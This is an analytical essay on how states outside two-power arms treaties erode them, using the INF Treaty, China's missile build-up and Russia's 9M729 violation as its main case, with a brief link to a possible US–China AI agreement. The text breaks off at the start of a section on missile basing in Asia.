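# Two-Power Treaties and the States Left Outside Them: The INF Treaty, China and a Possible US–China AI Agreement

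## How a limit between two powers can be undone by a state that never signed

In a bilateral arms control treaty, two states each agree to limit a type of weapon on condition that the other does the same. Most limits on nuclear arsenals took this form because, for decades, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) held "the lion's share" of the world's nuclear weapons, in the words of the Arms Control Association's *The Three-Competitor Future*. China and the other nuclear powers usually stayed out. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that their forces were small enough not to encroach on the limits between the two large powers, and while that remained true, their absence mattered little.

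The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the leading example of what can happen to a two-power limit when an outsider's arsenal grows. Under the treaty, Washington and Moscow gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. China never joined, and it built many such missiles. When the United States left in 2019, President Trump blamed Russian cheating but also pointed out that the treaty did not bind China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*. How much China contributed to the treaty's end remains unsettled. The question also matters for a newer idea, a US–China agreement to limit advanced AI, because such an agreement would leave other states and some firms free to keep building.

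A party is a state that a treaty binds. A non-party is a state that the treaty does not bind or, for AI, a firm that neither party's government can regulate. A treaty erodes when it loses value to a party because a non-party's capability grows. Erosion can happen whether or not the treaty formally ends.

### What the two sides exchange

In a treaty between two powers, each accepts limits on itself in exchange for limits on the other. The first US–Soviet agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles, signed in 1972 and reprinted in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *SALT I*, is an example. Both governments agreed not to start building any new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. They also accepted ceilings on submarine missile launchers, 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Although the ceilings were unequal, each government evidently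 thought the other's halt justified its own.

A treaty limiting two powers' weapons can lose value when a third state, not bound by it, builds up its own. Each party still benefits about as much from the other's restraint, but it has also given up weapons that could have been useful against the third state, and it needs those more as the third state arms. The treaty may still be worth keeping, since leaving it would release the other party too, but if the third state's arsenal grows enough, the treaty can become a net loss. The two parties may be affected unequally, and one that is far from the third state, or on good terms with it, may not be affected at all.

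A bargain is even harder to reach when the state outside it is friendly with one of the parties. Brookings' 2026 commentary *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* argues that Washington cannot accept limits under which Russia and China may each match it. Moscow and Beijing, it argues, would not accept limits that hold their combined total below that of the United States, Britain and France, so equal ceilings would not be stable.

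A state outside a two-power treaty has little reason to sign, because it already benefits from both parties' restraint without giving up anything itself. Baklitskiy (2019) writes in *What the End of the INF Treaty Means for China* that the treaty served for years as a security guarantee for Beijing, because the United States could not base intermediate-range missiles on the ground in Asia and China could therefore make do with a fairly small force of intercontinental missiles.

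### A worked example

In this invented example, a treaty caps two parties, A and B, at 100 units each. State C, which never signed, has 10 units and increases its stock by 25% a year. A's planners believe that A is safe only with at least twice as many units as C, so A loses its margin once C passes 50, even if A and B both comply with the treaty. C reaches 50 when 10 × 1.25^t = 50, which gives t = ln 5 / ln 1.25, or about 7.2 years.

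| Year | C's units at 25% growth | Units A needs | C's units at 10% growth | Units A needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 24 | 49 | 15 | 29 |
| 7 | 48 | 95 | 19 | 39 |
| 8 | 60 | 119 | 21 | 43 |
| 10 | 93 | 186 | 26 | 52 |

After four years, C still has less than a quarter of A's force and the treaty appears to be working. By year eight, A is 19 units short. If C grows at 10% instead, A keeps its margin for almost seventeen years. That difference is large compared with the length of real treaties. New START, the 2010 US–Russian agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years, according to the text in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*. Under a treaty of that length, 25% growth would leave A short before the first term ended, while with 10% growth the treaty would expire before A lost its margin,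 even if fully extended.

A's position also depends on what the treaty leaves it free to build. Suppose the treaty limits ground-launched missiles but lets A put equally good missiles on ships. In year eight, A can restore its margin by keeping its 100 missiles on land and adding 19 at sea. If a missile at sea costs twice as much as one on land, the treaty adds the price of 19 land missiles to A's spending, which is hardly a danger. By year ten the shortfall is 86 missiles, and the added expense is serious. A worse substitute, such as one that takes longer to fire or that A cannot keep on station all year, would make up less of the shortfall.

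The two-to-one requirement is the easiest number in the example to change, because A's own planners chose it. If they had required only parity with C, they would have had more than ten years. A government that wants to leave a treaty can therefore make the non-party look more threatening by raising its own requirement, even if it reports every fact about the non-party correctly.

### Four routes of erosion

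In the example, A visibly falls behind a non-party. This is the simplest way for a limit to be undone, and it can happen to treaties with many members too. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Russia has never joined the ban. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence* cited Russia's aggression and the growing military threat to NATO's eastern members, and asked for freedom of choice in weapons. The ministers were worried about the Russian army as a whole, so a non-party can put pressure on a limit with forces quite different from the ones the treaty covers.

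In a second route, a party that feels threatened by a non-party secretly builds the banned weapon and so keeps its treaty partner bound. When the weapon is discovered, the treaty appears to collapse because of an ordinary violation, and outsiders have to work out what the violator feared. The INF case shows how hard that is. In the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Coats dated Russia's secret work on a banned cruise missile to the mid-2000s. He said the intended targets of Russia's new precision missiles were European military and economic sites, and he did not mention China.

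Governments can also use a non-party as a pretext for leaving a treaty they want to leave for other reasons. This is hard to prove because motives are usually mixed. President George W. Bush cited both an outside danger and a wish to build in one sentence, quoted in *The United States' Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* (2002). He argued that the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences kept the United States from addressing "today's threat" and from pursuing "promising technology".

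Finally, the forbidden work can move to a non-party's territory. The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany in 1919, cut the German army to 100,000 men and barred it from having aircraft, armoured vehicles or submarines. Soviet Russia was not bound by the treaty. *Sowing the Wind*, by the historian Ian Johnson in War on the Rocks, describes how the German army used secret bases there between the mid-1920s and 1933. These were a flying school at Lipetsk, a tank ground at Kazan and two chemical weapons sites. Nearly 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers lived at Lipetsk over the years, and all seven German aircraft makers sent prototypes there. The Soviet side got training and technology in return. Germany resented the imposed treaty, so the case is a poor guide to how willing parties behave, but it shows that a host with its own reasons to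 help can make a ban much less effective. New START partly addressed this problem by forbidding either party to transfer the weapons it covered to third states, with an exemption for existing cooperation.

### Withdrawal clauses, and why they leave non-parties out

Arms treaties usually contain a withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave after giving notice. If a treaty has only two parties, one withdrawal ends it. Under New START, in the text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter "have jeopardized its supreme interests". It must tell the other party what the events were, and the treaty ends three months later. The INF Treaty required six months' notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX* cites similar provisions in the INF Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention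 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons.

Lawyers disagree about how much the clause restrains a departing state. The European Society of International Law's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* interprets the words "if it decides" as leaving every judgement to that state. In *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who both helped negotiate the NPT, take the stricter view that a state must give its reasons to the other members and to the UN Security Council, which may find them inadequate. This offers little help with a treaty like New START, where the notice goes only to the other party.

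The standard wording doesn't mention non-parties, but its drafters had them in mind. The wording comes from talks in Moscow in July 1963, where the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The first US–British draft would have let a party leave if "a State not a Party" held tests that might endanger its security. The negotiators knew this meant France and China. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17* records Lord Hailsham, for Britain, remarking that both sides had stated reservations, the Soviets about France and the Americans about China. Averell Harriman, for the United States, called a withdrawal clause essential because the Senate might reject a treaty without one.

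Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, thought it wrong to single out any state, even without naming it. Two days later, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, he asked for broader language that would cover nuclear explosions without mentioning them, and said the negotiators would all understand what it referred to. Bunn and Timerbaev explain that Gromyko did not want to hint to China that the drafters had its future conduct in mind. The negotiators resolved the issue partly by changing the English translation and leaving the Russian text as it was. In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*, Harriman accepted the Soviet text once the English read "extraordinary events" and "subject matter" instead of "extraordinary circumstances" and "contents". At the same meeting, Gromyko warned that Moscow would want to re-examine the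 situation if France refused to join and continued testing.

So the vagueness was deliberate. According to *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004), it let both powers allude to outsiders without specifying them. Later drafters reused the wording.

Governments that wanted a more explicit right to respond to a build-up by outside states have mostly had to state it outside the treaty. In May 1972 the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov declared that if America's NATO allies built more missile submarines than they already had or were building, the Soviet Union would have the right to a matching increase. The American negotiator rejected the claim, then rejected it again after Semenov repeated it on the day of signing. Russia's law of 2000 ratifying START II, a treaty with the United States to cut long-range weapons, lists the events that would justify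 leaving. One of them, as translated in the Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification*, is a threatening build-up of strategic arms by states not party to the treaty. The United States had not agreed to that law. The main exception is the naval treaties of the 1930s, which had escalator clauses that let the parties exceed a limit without leaving the treaty when a non-party built beyond it.

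### Three tests for blaming a non-party

Since the clause says so little, the reasons for a treaty's end have to come from other evidence, and it is easy to see a pattern where there is none. The Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022) found some signs of action and reaction among Washington, Moscow and Beijing, but concluded that other factors had driven much of what the three did with their nuclear forces. Three questions help to sort the cases:

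1. Did the non-party's growth come before the party's decision?
2. Did the party's own military say that the limit hurt?
3. Would the party have stayed if the other party had complied?

Timing is the easiest test to apply, but it proves the least. The outside state's growth cannot have caused a decision to leave that came before it, though a forecast of that growth could have. Even if the growth came first, it may be a coincidence. In the worked example, any exit after year eight would pass the test, whatever its cause. The relevant date is that of the decision, which can be years before the announcement. If the treaty ended over a violation, the first decision to examine is the decision to cheat.

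The military's view matters because officers know what they could use instead of a banned weapon. Armed forces tend to want more options, so a general's complaint about a limit is weak evidence that it did harm, but a general's statement that the forces can manage without the weapon is fairly strong evidence that it did not. Testimony from before the decision is more reliable than testimony from after it, when officers are defending a policy.

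The most telling of the three questions is whether the party would have stayed if its partner had complied, but no one can observe the answer. If it would have stayed, the partner's cheating ended the treaty, and the non-party matters only if it was the reason for the cheating. If the party would have left anyway, and its military had reason to complain, the case against the non-party is strong. Governments sometimes say what they would have done. After giving notice under the INF Treaty in February 2019, the United States said it would consider revoking the notice if Russia returned to full and verifiable compliance, according to an op-ed setting out the American position in The Moscow Times (2019). Taken at face value, that counts against China as the cause. But a government gives up nothing by making an offer it expects to be refused, so officials' plans and requests from before the notice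 are better evidence than the offer that came with it.

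## The INF Treaty and China's missiles, 1987 to 2019

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km within three years of its entry into force, and never to produce or test such missiles again. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts in an arc, while a cruise missile flies on wings like an aircraft. The treaty had no end date and covered missiles carrying ordinary explosives as well as nuclear ones.

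The ban covered only land-based missiles, so both countries could keep missiles of the same range on ships, submarines and aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains that they could even test a naval missile from the ground, as long as they fired it from a fixed launcher used only for tests.

The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles by May 1991, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Most were Soviet. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) counts 889 Soviet missiles with ranges above 1,000 km and 957 with shorter ranges, compared with 677 and 169 American ones. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, mobile missiles that carried three warheads each, while every American missile carried one.

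Inspectors from each country checked the other's declared missiles, watched their destruction, and could return at short notice to sites listed in the treaty. They were also stationed permanently outside one missile factory in each country. No earlier US–Soviet treaty had allowed such intrusive inspections. The inspections ended in May 2001, after which each government relied on satellites and other intelligence. According to the United States, Russia began secret work on a banned missile only a few years later. Inspectors might have missed this work even if inspections had continued, because they could visit only the listed sites.

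### Third countries in the original bargain

The talks began because NATO was alarmed by the SS-20, a missile the Soviet Union started deploying in the 1970s that could hit most of Western Europe from Soviet territory. In December 1979 the alliance decided to station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and to seek limits on such weapons in the meantime. In November 1981 Reagan proposed that both sides give up these missiles entirely.

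The first non-parties to become an issue in the INF talks were Britain and France, American allies whose nuclear forces Moscow wanted to count. The Soviet Union's opening offer was a ceiling of 300 medium-range missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft for each side, with British and French forces counting towards the Western 300. Washington refused because it had agreed with its allies that any treaty must cover only the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1985 the Soviet Union proposed a variant that would allow it as many SS-20 warheads as the United States, Britain and France had between them. In February 1987 it accepted the exclusion of British and French forces but reserved its demand for later negotiations, according to Schroeder (1987), in *Arms Control and British and French Nuclear Forces*.

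West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles caused a late dispute. They had ranges of under 1,000 km, and the United States held their nuclear warheads. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that when the two powers agreed to abolish shorter-range missiles as well, the Pentagon proposed converting Pershing IIs into shorter-range missiles and giving them to West Germany. An ally could then have kept weapons that the treaty took away from the United States. American negotiators insisted that a treaty between two countries could not deal with a third country's weapons. Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved the dispute on 26 August 1987 by promising, outside the treaty, to scrap the 72 missiles if the two powers scrapped theirs.

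The other difficulty was the Soviet missiles in Asia. Moscow's early proposals covered only Europe, but SS-20s could move quickly, and from the eastern Soviet Union they could reach most of Asia. Washington therefore wanted global limits, though it wavered. On 6 February 1986 Reagan wrote to the Japanese prime minister, Yasuhiro Nakasone, that he was leaning towards eliminating the missiles in Europe first and halving those aimed at Asia, according to declassified letters reported by Japan Press Weekly. Nakasone replied four days later that this could undermine Japan's confidence in American nuclear protection, and his foreign ministry pressed for eliminating the missiles in Asia too. On 22 February Reagan promised to propose eliminating them in both regions by the end of 1989 (Japan Press Weekly 2018).

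Even so, when Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik that October, they agreed on 100 warheads each, with none in Europe. The Soviet Union would have kept 33 SS-20s in Asia, and the United States could have stored 100 missiles at home. In July 1987, Gorbachev agreed to give up the missiles in Asia too.

This last concession made China relevant to the treaty. Under the Reykjavik terms, Russia would have kept a small legal force within range of China, and the United States would have had missiles and trained crews to build on. The global ban left both countries without any such missiles. In 1985 the Soviet Union had offered to freeze its missiles in Asia on condition that the strategic situation there did not change, which would have let it end the freeze if a neighbour armed. The final treaty had no such condition. Caspar Weinberger, the US defense secretary, argued for keeping some non-nuclear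 missiles of INF range, but Reagan overruled him. Thirty years later the Pentagon wanted that kind of missile for use against China.

### Russia's complaint about its neighbours

Russians began objecting to the treaty well before Americans did. Shephard Media's *US withdrawal from INF upsets China* traces the complaint to the 1990s, when China began fielding the DF-11 and DF-15, truck-mounted short-range ballistic missiles with conventional warheads. China aimed most of them at Taiwan, but Moscow noticed that it could not have equivalent missiles. According to the American account in The Moscow Times, senior Russian officials were asking as early as 2004 whether the United States wanted to leave the treaty with Russia.

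In 2007 Sergei Ivanov, Russia's defence minister until that year, told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so that it could deploy missiles "to counter Iran, Pakistan, and China." The Congressional Research Service quotes the remark from Gates's memoir. Vladimir Putin gave a different reason the same year, when he threatened to leave so that Russia could target the missile defences that the United States planned to build in Poland and the Czech Republic. The Russian government therefore had two objections to the treaty, which makes its later behaviour hard to interpret.

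Russia first tried to bring its neighbours into the treaty. On 25 October 2007 its representative asked the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee to consider widening it, according to the United Nations' *Number of Missiles Relevant to Treaty Grows ‘Quantitatively and Qualitatively’ Each Day* (2007). The United States backed the idea, and the two governments issued a joint appeal, which they circulated to all UN members through the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 October 2007 from the Permanent Representatives* (2007). In the appeal, printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Joint U.S.-Russian Statement on the Treaty on the Elimination of Intermediate-Range* (2007), they complained that more and more countries were acquiring missiles of the kind the treaty banned, while it limited "only […] a few states, primarily Russia and the United States". They invited "all interested countries"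 to discuss renouncing the missiles, destroying them and ending the programmes that produced them.

The appeal named no country, set no timetable and offered nothing in return, and no new state joined. A country with these missiles would have had to destroy them in exchange for restraint that Washington and Moscow were already supposed to show.

The treaty had gained members once before, after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The United States treated twelve former Soviet republics as successors to the treaty, and Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine took an active part in it. The successors inherited an obligation that the Soviet Union had already carried out, whereas China, India, Pakistan and Iran would have had to accept a new one and give up weapons they were still building.

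Russian officials kept up the complaint after 2007. Anatoly Antonov, a deputy defence minister, said in August 2014 that almost 30 countries had intermediate-range missiles and that most of them were close to Russia. A month earlier, the United States had publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty.

### The 9M729

The accusation concerned a ground-launched cruise missile that Russia calls the 9M729 and NATO calls the SSC-8. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, Russia hid the violation by splitting the tests between two launchers. It first flew the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for naval and air-launched missiles. It then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher, which would have been legal for a short-range weapon. Each test looked permissible by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile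 land-based missile with a banned range.

The method worked for several years. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official in charge of the issue, told Congress in 2015 that Washington had known of cruise missile tests since 2008 but at first had no reason to assume the missile was meant for use on land. The Obama administration mentioned its concerns to Congress in late 2011, raised them with Russia in 2013 and made them public in July 2014. In March 2017 General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed that Russia had deployed the missile. PBS's *Russia deployed banned missile, U.S. general says* reported that one unit was at the Kapustin Yar test site and another had moved to an operational base in December 2016.

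Russia denied violating the treaty, but its account changed. It did not admit that the missile existed until an American official, Christopher Ford, gave its Russian name, 9M729, in a November 2017 speech, which CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* describes. Russia then maintained that the 9M729 was an upgraded short-range missile and that it had flown less than 480 km in a maximum-range test in September 2017. In January 2019 it showed foreign military attachés the missile's launch canister and said that the extra length made room for a bigger warhead. American and NATO officials did not attend. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, so seeing the canister could not establish the missile's range.

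Russia made its own accusations, objecting to American target missiles, armed drones, and above all the missile-defence site in Romania, where the United States had installed a land version of a launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. Washington replied that the Romanian version lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks. The Congressional Research Service judged that the launcher did not meet the treaty's definition of a banned one, but thought it might be hard to convince Russia of the difference because the treaty did not require the two versions to look different. At a last meeting in Geneva in January 2019, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to demonstrate the 9M729's range in exchange for a demonstration of the launchers in Romania, but the Americans would accept only the destruction of the missile.

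Later evidence favours the American account. In Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025), a senior Ukrainian official said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025. One missile flew more than 1,200 km on 5 October, according to a military source cited in The War Zone's *Russia’s Treaty-Busting Screwdriver Cruise Missile Used Against Ukraine* (2025). If so, it flew at least two and a half times the maximum range Russia had stated. Ukraine has an interest in making the claim, but it also had the chance to track the missile.

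The United States gave Russia's violation as its official legal ground for leaving the treaty, and its legal argument did not involve China. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in "material breach" on 4 December 2018, and NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the finding the same day. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August.

### The American case against the treaty

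China was part of the political case for leaving the treaty. Trump named it alongside Russia when he announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would withdraw. According to the Congressional Research Service, the announcement surprised many observers because his administration had adopted a plan ten months earlier to bring Russia back into compliance. A senior State Department official had called the treaty "a pillar of international security and stability".

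Before becoming Trump's national security adviser in April 2018, John Bolton had long argued that the treaty constrained the United States while China, North Korea and Iran faced no limits, and that Washington should treat Moscow's breach as "an opportunity to withdraw". The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggested that Bolton's views explained the US withdrawal better than Russia's violation did. In *Why China Is Worried About the End of the INF Treaty* (2018), Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear policy scholar then based in Beijing, acknowledged Bolton's influence but gave more weight to a long-standing worry in Washington that the treaty kept the United States from countering China's missiles.

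Admiral Harry Harris, then commander of US forces in the Pacific, told Congress in April 2017 that China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles and that about 95% of them would violate the INF Treaty if China were a member. Analysts at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research body, reached the same percentage three years later, according to Defense News' *China could lose 95% of ballistic, cruise missiles under strategic arms control* (2020).

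Very few of these missiles were nuclear. The National Interest's *China's Missiles Are a Dumb Reason for America to Quit the INF* cites a Federation of American Scientists estimate that China had about 120 land-based missiles able to carry nuclear warheads, most of them intercontinental and so outside the treaty's range limits. That leaves fewer than 60 nuclear-capable missiles among roughly 1,900 in the banned class. The rest were conventional weapons for a regional war, and China could use them against Taiwan, American air bases and ships approaching its coast.

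The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the INF Treaty* argues that the treaty existed only to keep the nuclear relationship between Washington and Moscow stable, so improvements in China's conventional missiles were no reason to abandon it. That may be a fair account of the treaty's purpose, but the treaty also banned conventional missiles everywhere, so it could still weaken the US military position in Asia.

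How much the INF Treaty's limits on land-based missiles hurt the United States depended on what it could use instead. Advocates of new land-based missiles thought the alternatives were poor, because air bases in the region were vulnerable to attack and ships had other missions. Missiles on trucks could be hidden, and they did not need a bomber or destroyer to carry them. Some advocates also wanted to threaten targets deep inside China, which would force Beijing to spend money on defending its interior that it might otherwise spend on attacking American forces.

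*Leaving the INF Treaty Won't Help Trump Counter China* (Vaddi 2019) estimated that the Pershing II would have cost about $10.7 million per missile in current prices, against about $1.2 million for a Tomahawk or for the JASSM-ER, a cruise missile that bombers carry. Advocates replied that the ships and bombers were the expensive part. The table uses Vaddi's prices but counts the full price of the ship or aircraft against a single load of missiles, the method least favourable to sea- and air-launched missiles.

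| System | Launcher or carrier | Missiles per load | Total cost per missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pershing II | Mobile launcher | 1 | About $25 million |
| JASSM-ER | B-1B bomber, $400 million | 24 | About $18 million |
| Tomahawk | Destroyer, up to $1.8 billion | 90 | $21–23 million |

Even on these terms, land-based ballistic missiles were poor value. A truck-launched Tomahawk would be better value because it needs only a cheap launcher, and the Pentagon planned to test roughly this kind of system first. But Guam, the nearest American territory that Vaddi considered suitable, is nearly 3,000 km from China, beyond the range of any cruise missile in the American inventory at the time. The United States would therefore have to find an ally closer to China to host the Tomahawks or develop a new long-range missile for Guam, which would be slow and expensive.

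No ally had agreed to host the missiles. Japan's prime minister called the American withdrawal "undesirable", and local governors could have obstructed a deployment. South Korea had recently accepted an American missile-defence battery, and China had responded with informal sanctions that by some estimates cost South Korea more than $7 billion. The Philippine president was courting Chinese investment. Vaddi thought Australia was the most likely host among the allies, but much of China is more than 5,500 km away. Guam is only about 30 miles long and 10 miles wide, so there would be few places to hide mobile missiles.

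Trying to make China defend more territory risked a missile race, for which China already had the factories, crews and land. Vaddi expected it to respond with more missiles, and Zhao reported that Chinese officials were confident of outcompeting the United States near their own coast.

Opponents of withdrawal could also cite General Selva. After a hearing on 8 March 2017, Representative Mike Rogers asked him in writing whether the treaty prevented the US military from meeting any of its requirements. Selva answered that there were "no military requirements we cannot currently satisfy" because of the treaty, according to the hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives. He explained that the military needed to hit targets at INF ranges but did not have to do so from the ground. The United States had thousands of Tomahawks and JASSMs, and each of its four converted missile submarines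 could carry 154 Tomahawks.

Selva also conceded that ground-based missiles would increase "both the operational flexibility and the scale" of American strikes at these ranges, and that the treaty would be an obstacle if a major geopolitical shift created a specific need for them. His answer was therefore a judgement about 2017 that China's growth might eventually change. Later that year he told senators that the United States could respond to Russia's missile with research that stayed within the treaty, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Can Respond to Russian Violations Without Breaking INF Treaty* reports.

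Some people who accepted that Russia was cheating still thought leaving would be a mistake. Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, told Congress that Moscow might welcome an American exit and should "alone pay the political and diplomatic price" of ending the treaty. Russia had a missile in service, while on the day the treaty ended the U.S. Department of Defense described its own missile programmes as "in the early stages".

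### Why China wanted the treaty to survive without it

China opposed the American withdrawal from the treaty but refused to join it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, sees the two positions as an implicit admission that China gained from being free to build missiles that others could not. This reading is correct but incomplete, because China also had reasons for fear. Zhao described a concern among Chinese strategists that American missiles near the coast, even with conventional warheads, could destroy much of China's small nuclear force before it could be used. The strategists also expected Washington to exaggerate the Chinese threat to persuade China's neighbours to accept the missiles.

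To join the treaty, China would have had to destroy about 95% of its ground-launched missiles. The United States would have destroyed nothing, since it had none of the banned missiles left, and it would have kept its Tomahawks, bombers and submarines. China relied on land-based missiles because it was preparing to fight near its own shores against an opponent with much stronger naval and air forces. A ban on land-based missiles alone suited that opponent far better. An agreement that also limited missiles at sea and in the air might have been fairer to China, but the joint appeal of 2007 had not mentioned them.

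According to Zhao, many Chinese strategists distrusted arms control, which they saw as a game of power politics, and suspected that both Washington and Moscow had been secretly preparing for years to escape from the INF Treaty. Their suspicion had some basis in Russia's case. Zhao himself thought Beijing should reconsider arms control, because a country with a top-tier military could no longer count on others to restrain themselves while it built up its forces. China's separate reasons for refusing limits on its nuclear arsenal are covered in the discussion of New START.

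### Did China's missiles end the treaty?

China's build-up of conventionally armed missiles in the banned class began early enough to be a plausible cause of the treaty's collapse. It started in the 1990s, before Russia decided to cheat and long before Trump decided to leave.

The military evidence is more divided. Selva's testimony, given well before the decision, counts heavily against China as the cause. But Harris told senators in March 2018 that the treaty was one reason the United States had no ground-based weapon that could threaten China. A Pacific commander would feel the lack of such a weapon more than an officer responsible for the forces as a whole. The two statements are compatible, since the military could want land-based missiles in Asia and still manage without them. On balance, the limit was an inconvenience in 2017 and was probably becoming a greater one.

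In December 2017 the United States was apparently still willing to stay in the treaty. The administration promised to stop its missile research and lift its sanctions if Russia returned to compliance, eight months after Harris had given Congress the figures on China. China's arsenal cannot have changed enough by October 2018 to explain the decision to leave. Bolton's arrival explains it better, although officials were also losing patience with Russia. James Mattis, the defense secretary, who had earlier thought that the violation gave Russia no significant military advantage, called the situation "untenable" that month.

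By then, Russian compliance might no longer have been enough. According to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar in November 2018, any fix would probably have to involve China as well. But if Russia had never cheated, Bolton would have had to persuade Trump to leave a treaty that was working and defend the decision to European allies who valued it. His case would have rested on Chinese missiles that the Pentagon said it could handle. That would have been much harder, though he might have managed it, since Trump made such decisions with little consultation. China's missiles gave some American officials a real reason to want to leave, but the Russian violation seems to have made leaving possible in 2018.

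Russia's violation may also have been a response to non-parties. Ivanov's remark to Gates, the 2004 soundings and the 2007 appeal support this, and all came around the time the secret programme was starting. There were also reports that Russia would station another new missile, the RS-26, at Irkutsk in Siberia, within range of China but not of Europe. However, the RS-26 had flown far enough in one test to count as intercontinental, and the United States never found it in violation.

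Most of the evidence suggests that Russia built the 9M729 with Europe in mind. Selva told Congress that Russia had deployed it to threaten NATO facilities. Yuriy Baluyevskiy, a former head of the Russian General Staff, said in 2014 that missiles of INF range aimed at cities in Poland, Romania and the Baltic states would "cool the heads of these states' leaders." A Russian minister who wanted American consent to leave the treaty also had good reason to talk about Iran and China, since he could not expect the United States to help Russia threaten NATO.

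Russia's decision to violate the treaty secretly is weak evidence of whether China or Europe was its main concern. If it was China, Russia could have cited Chinese missiles as an extraordinary event and withdrawn openly. But open withdrawal would have freed the United States to put missiles back in Europe, so Russia had a reason for secrecy in either case. Europe is still the better explanation for this particular missile, though Russia's neighbours probably help to explain why Moscow no longer valued the treaty by the time it began building the missile.

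## What leaving the INF Treaty changed, 2019 to 2026

On 3 August 2019, the day after the treaty lapsed, the US defense secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted ground-launched missiles in Asia, preferably within months. The first launcher arrived four years and eight months later. That delay is a reason to doubt that the treaty was the main obstacle to the United States deploying such missiles against China.

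### What the United States built

Soon after the treaty ended, on 18 August 2019, the Pentagon fired a Tomahawk cruise missile more than 500 km from a land-based launcher in California. In December it tested a ballistic missile that also flew more than 500 km. The August test used a version of the Mark 41, the naval launcher that the United States had installed on land in Romania, which made Russia's complaint about the Romanian site harder to dismiss.

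The Army then bought Typhon, which also uses the Mark 41. Each launcher is a trailer carrying four missiles, so a battery of four launchers can fire 16 without reloading. Typhon fires Tomahawks, which have a range of about 1,600 km, and the shorter-range SM-6, which can hit ships and aircraft. Both missiles were already in production, and Marianas Variety's *US Typhon missile system's presence in Japan sharpens Asia arms race* reported that military planners expected this to help the United States and its allies catch up with China. The Army received its first battery in late 2022. It also dropped the 499 km range limit it had set for its new Precision Strike Missile, a short-range ballistic missile first delivered in December 2023.

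Dark Eagle, the Army's hypersonic missile, took much longer. A rocket accelerates a glider to more than five times the speed of sound, and the glider then steers to the target without an engine. Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General* gives its range as more than 1,700 miles (about 2,700 km). In September 2023 the Army postponed fielding to the end of that year because tests kept revealing faults (Judson, 2023, *US Army's Dark Eagle hypersonic weapon fielding delayed to year's end*). Two years later the first battery still lacked its full load of eight missiles (Judson, 2025, *US Army's first hypersonic battery to be fully equipped by December*). Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the Army's munitions programmes, called the battery "fully fielded" in November 2026, in an interview relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*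 (2026). Second and third batteries are in preparation (Eastman, 2026, *Army*).

Typhon is a better measure than Dark Eagle of what withdrawal from the INF Treaty made possible. The treaty clearly banned Typhon, which fires Tomahawks from a mobile launcher on land. It probably did not ban Dark Eagle, because it covered only ballistic missiles and self-propelled cruise missiles, and an unpowered glider is neither. The Army tested a forerunner of Dark Eagle over the Pacific in 2011, while the treaty was in force.

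### Hosts in Asia

In 2019 the prospects for basing looked poor, and within days of Esper's remark Australia's prime minister ruled out hosting the missiles.

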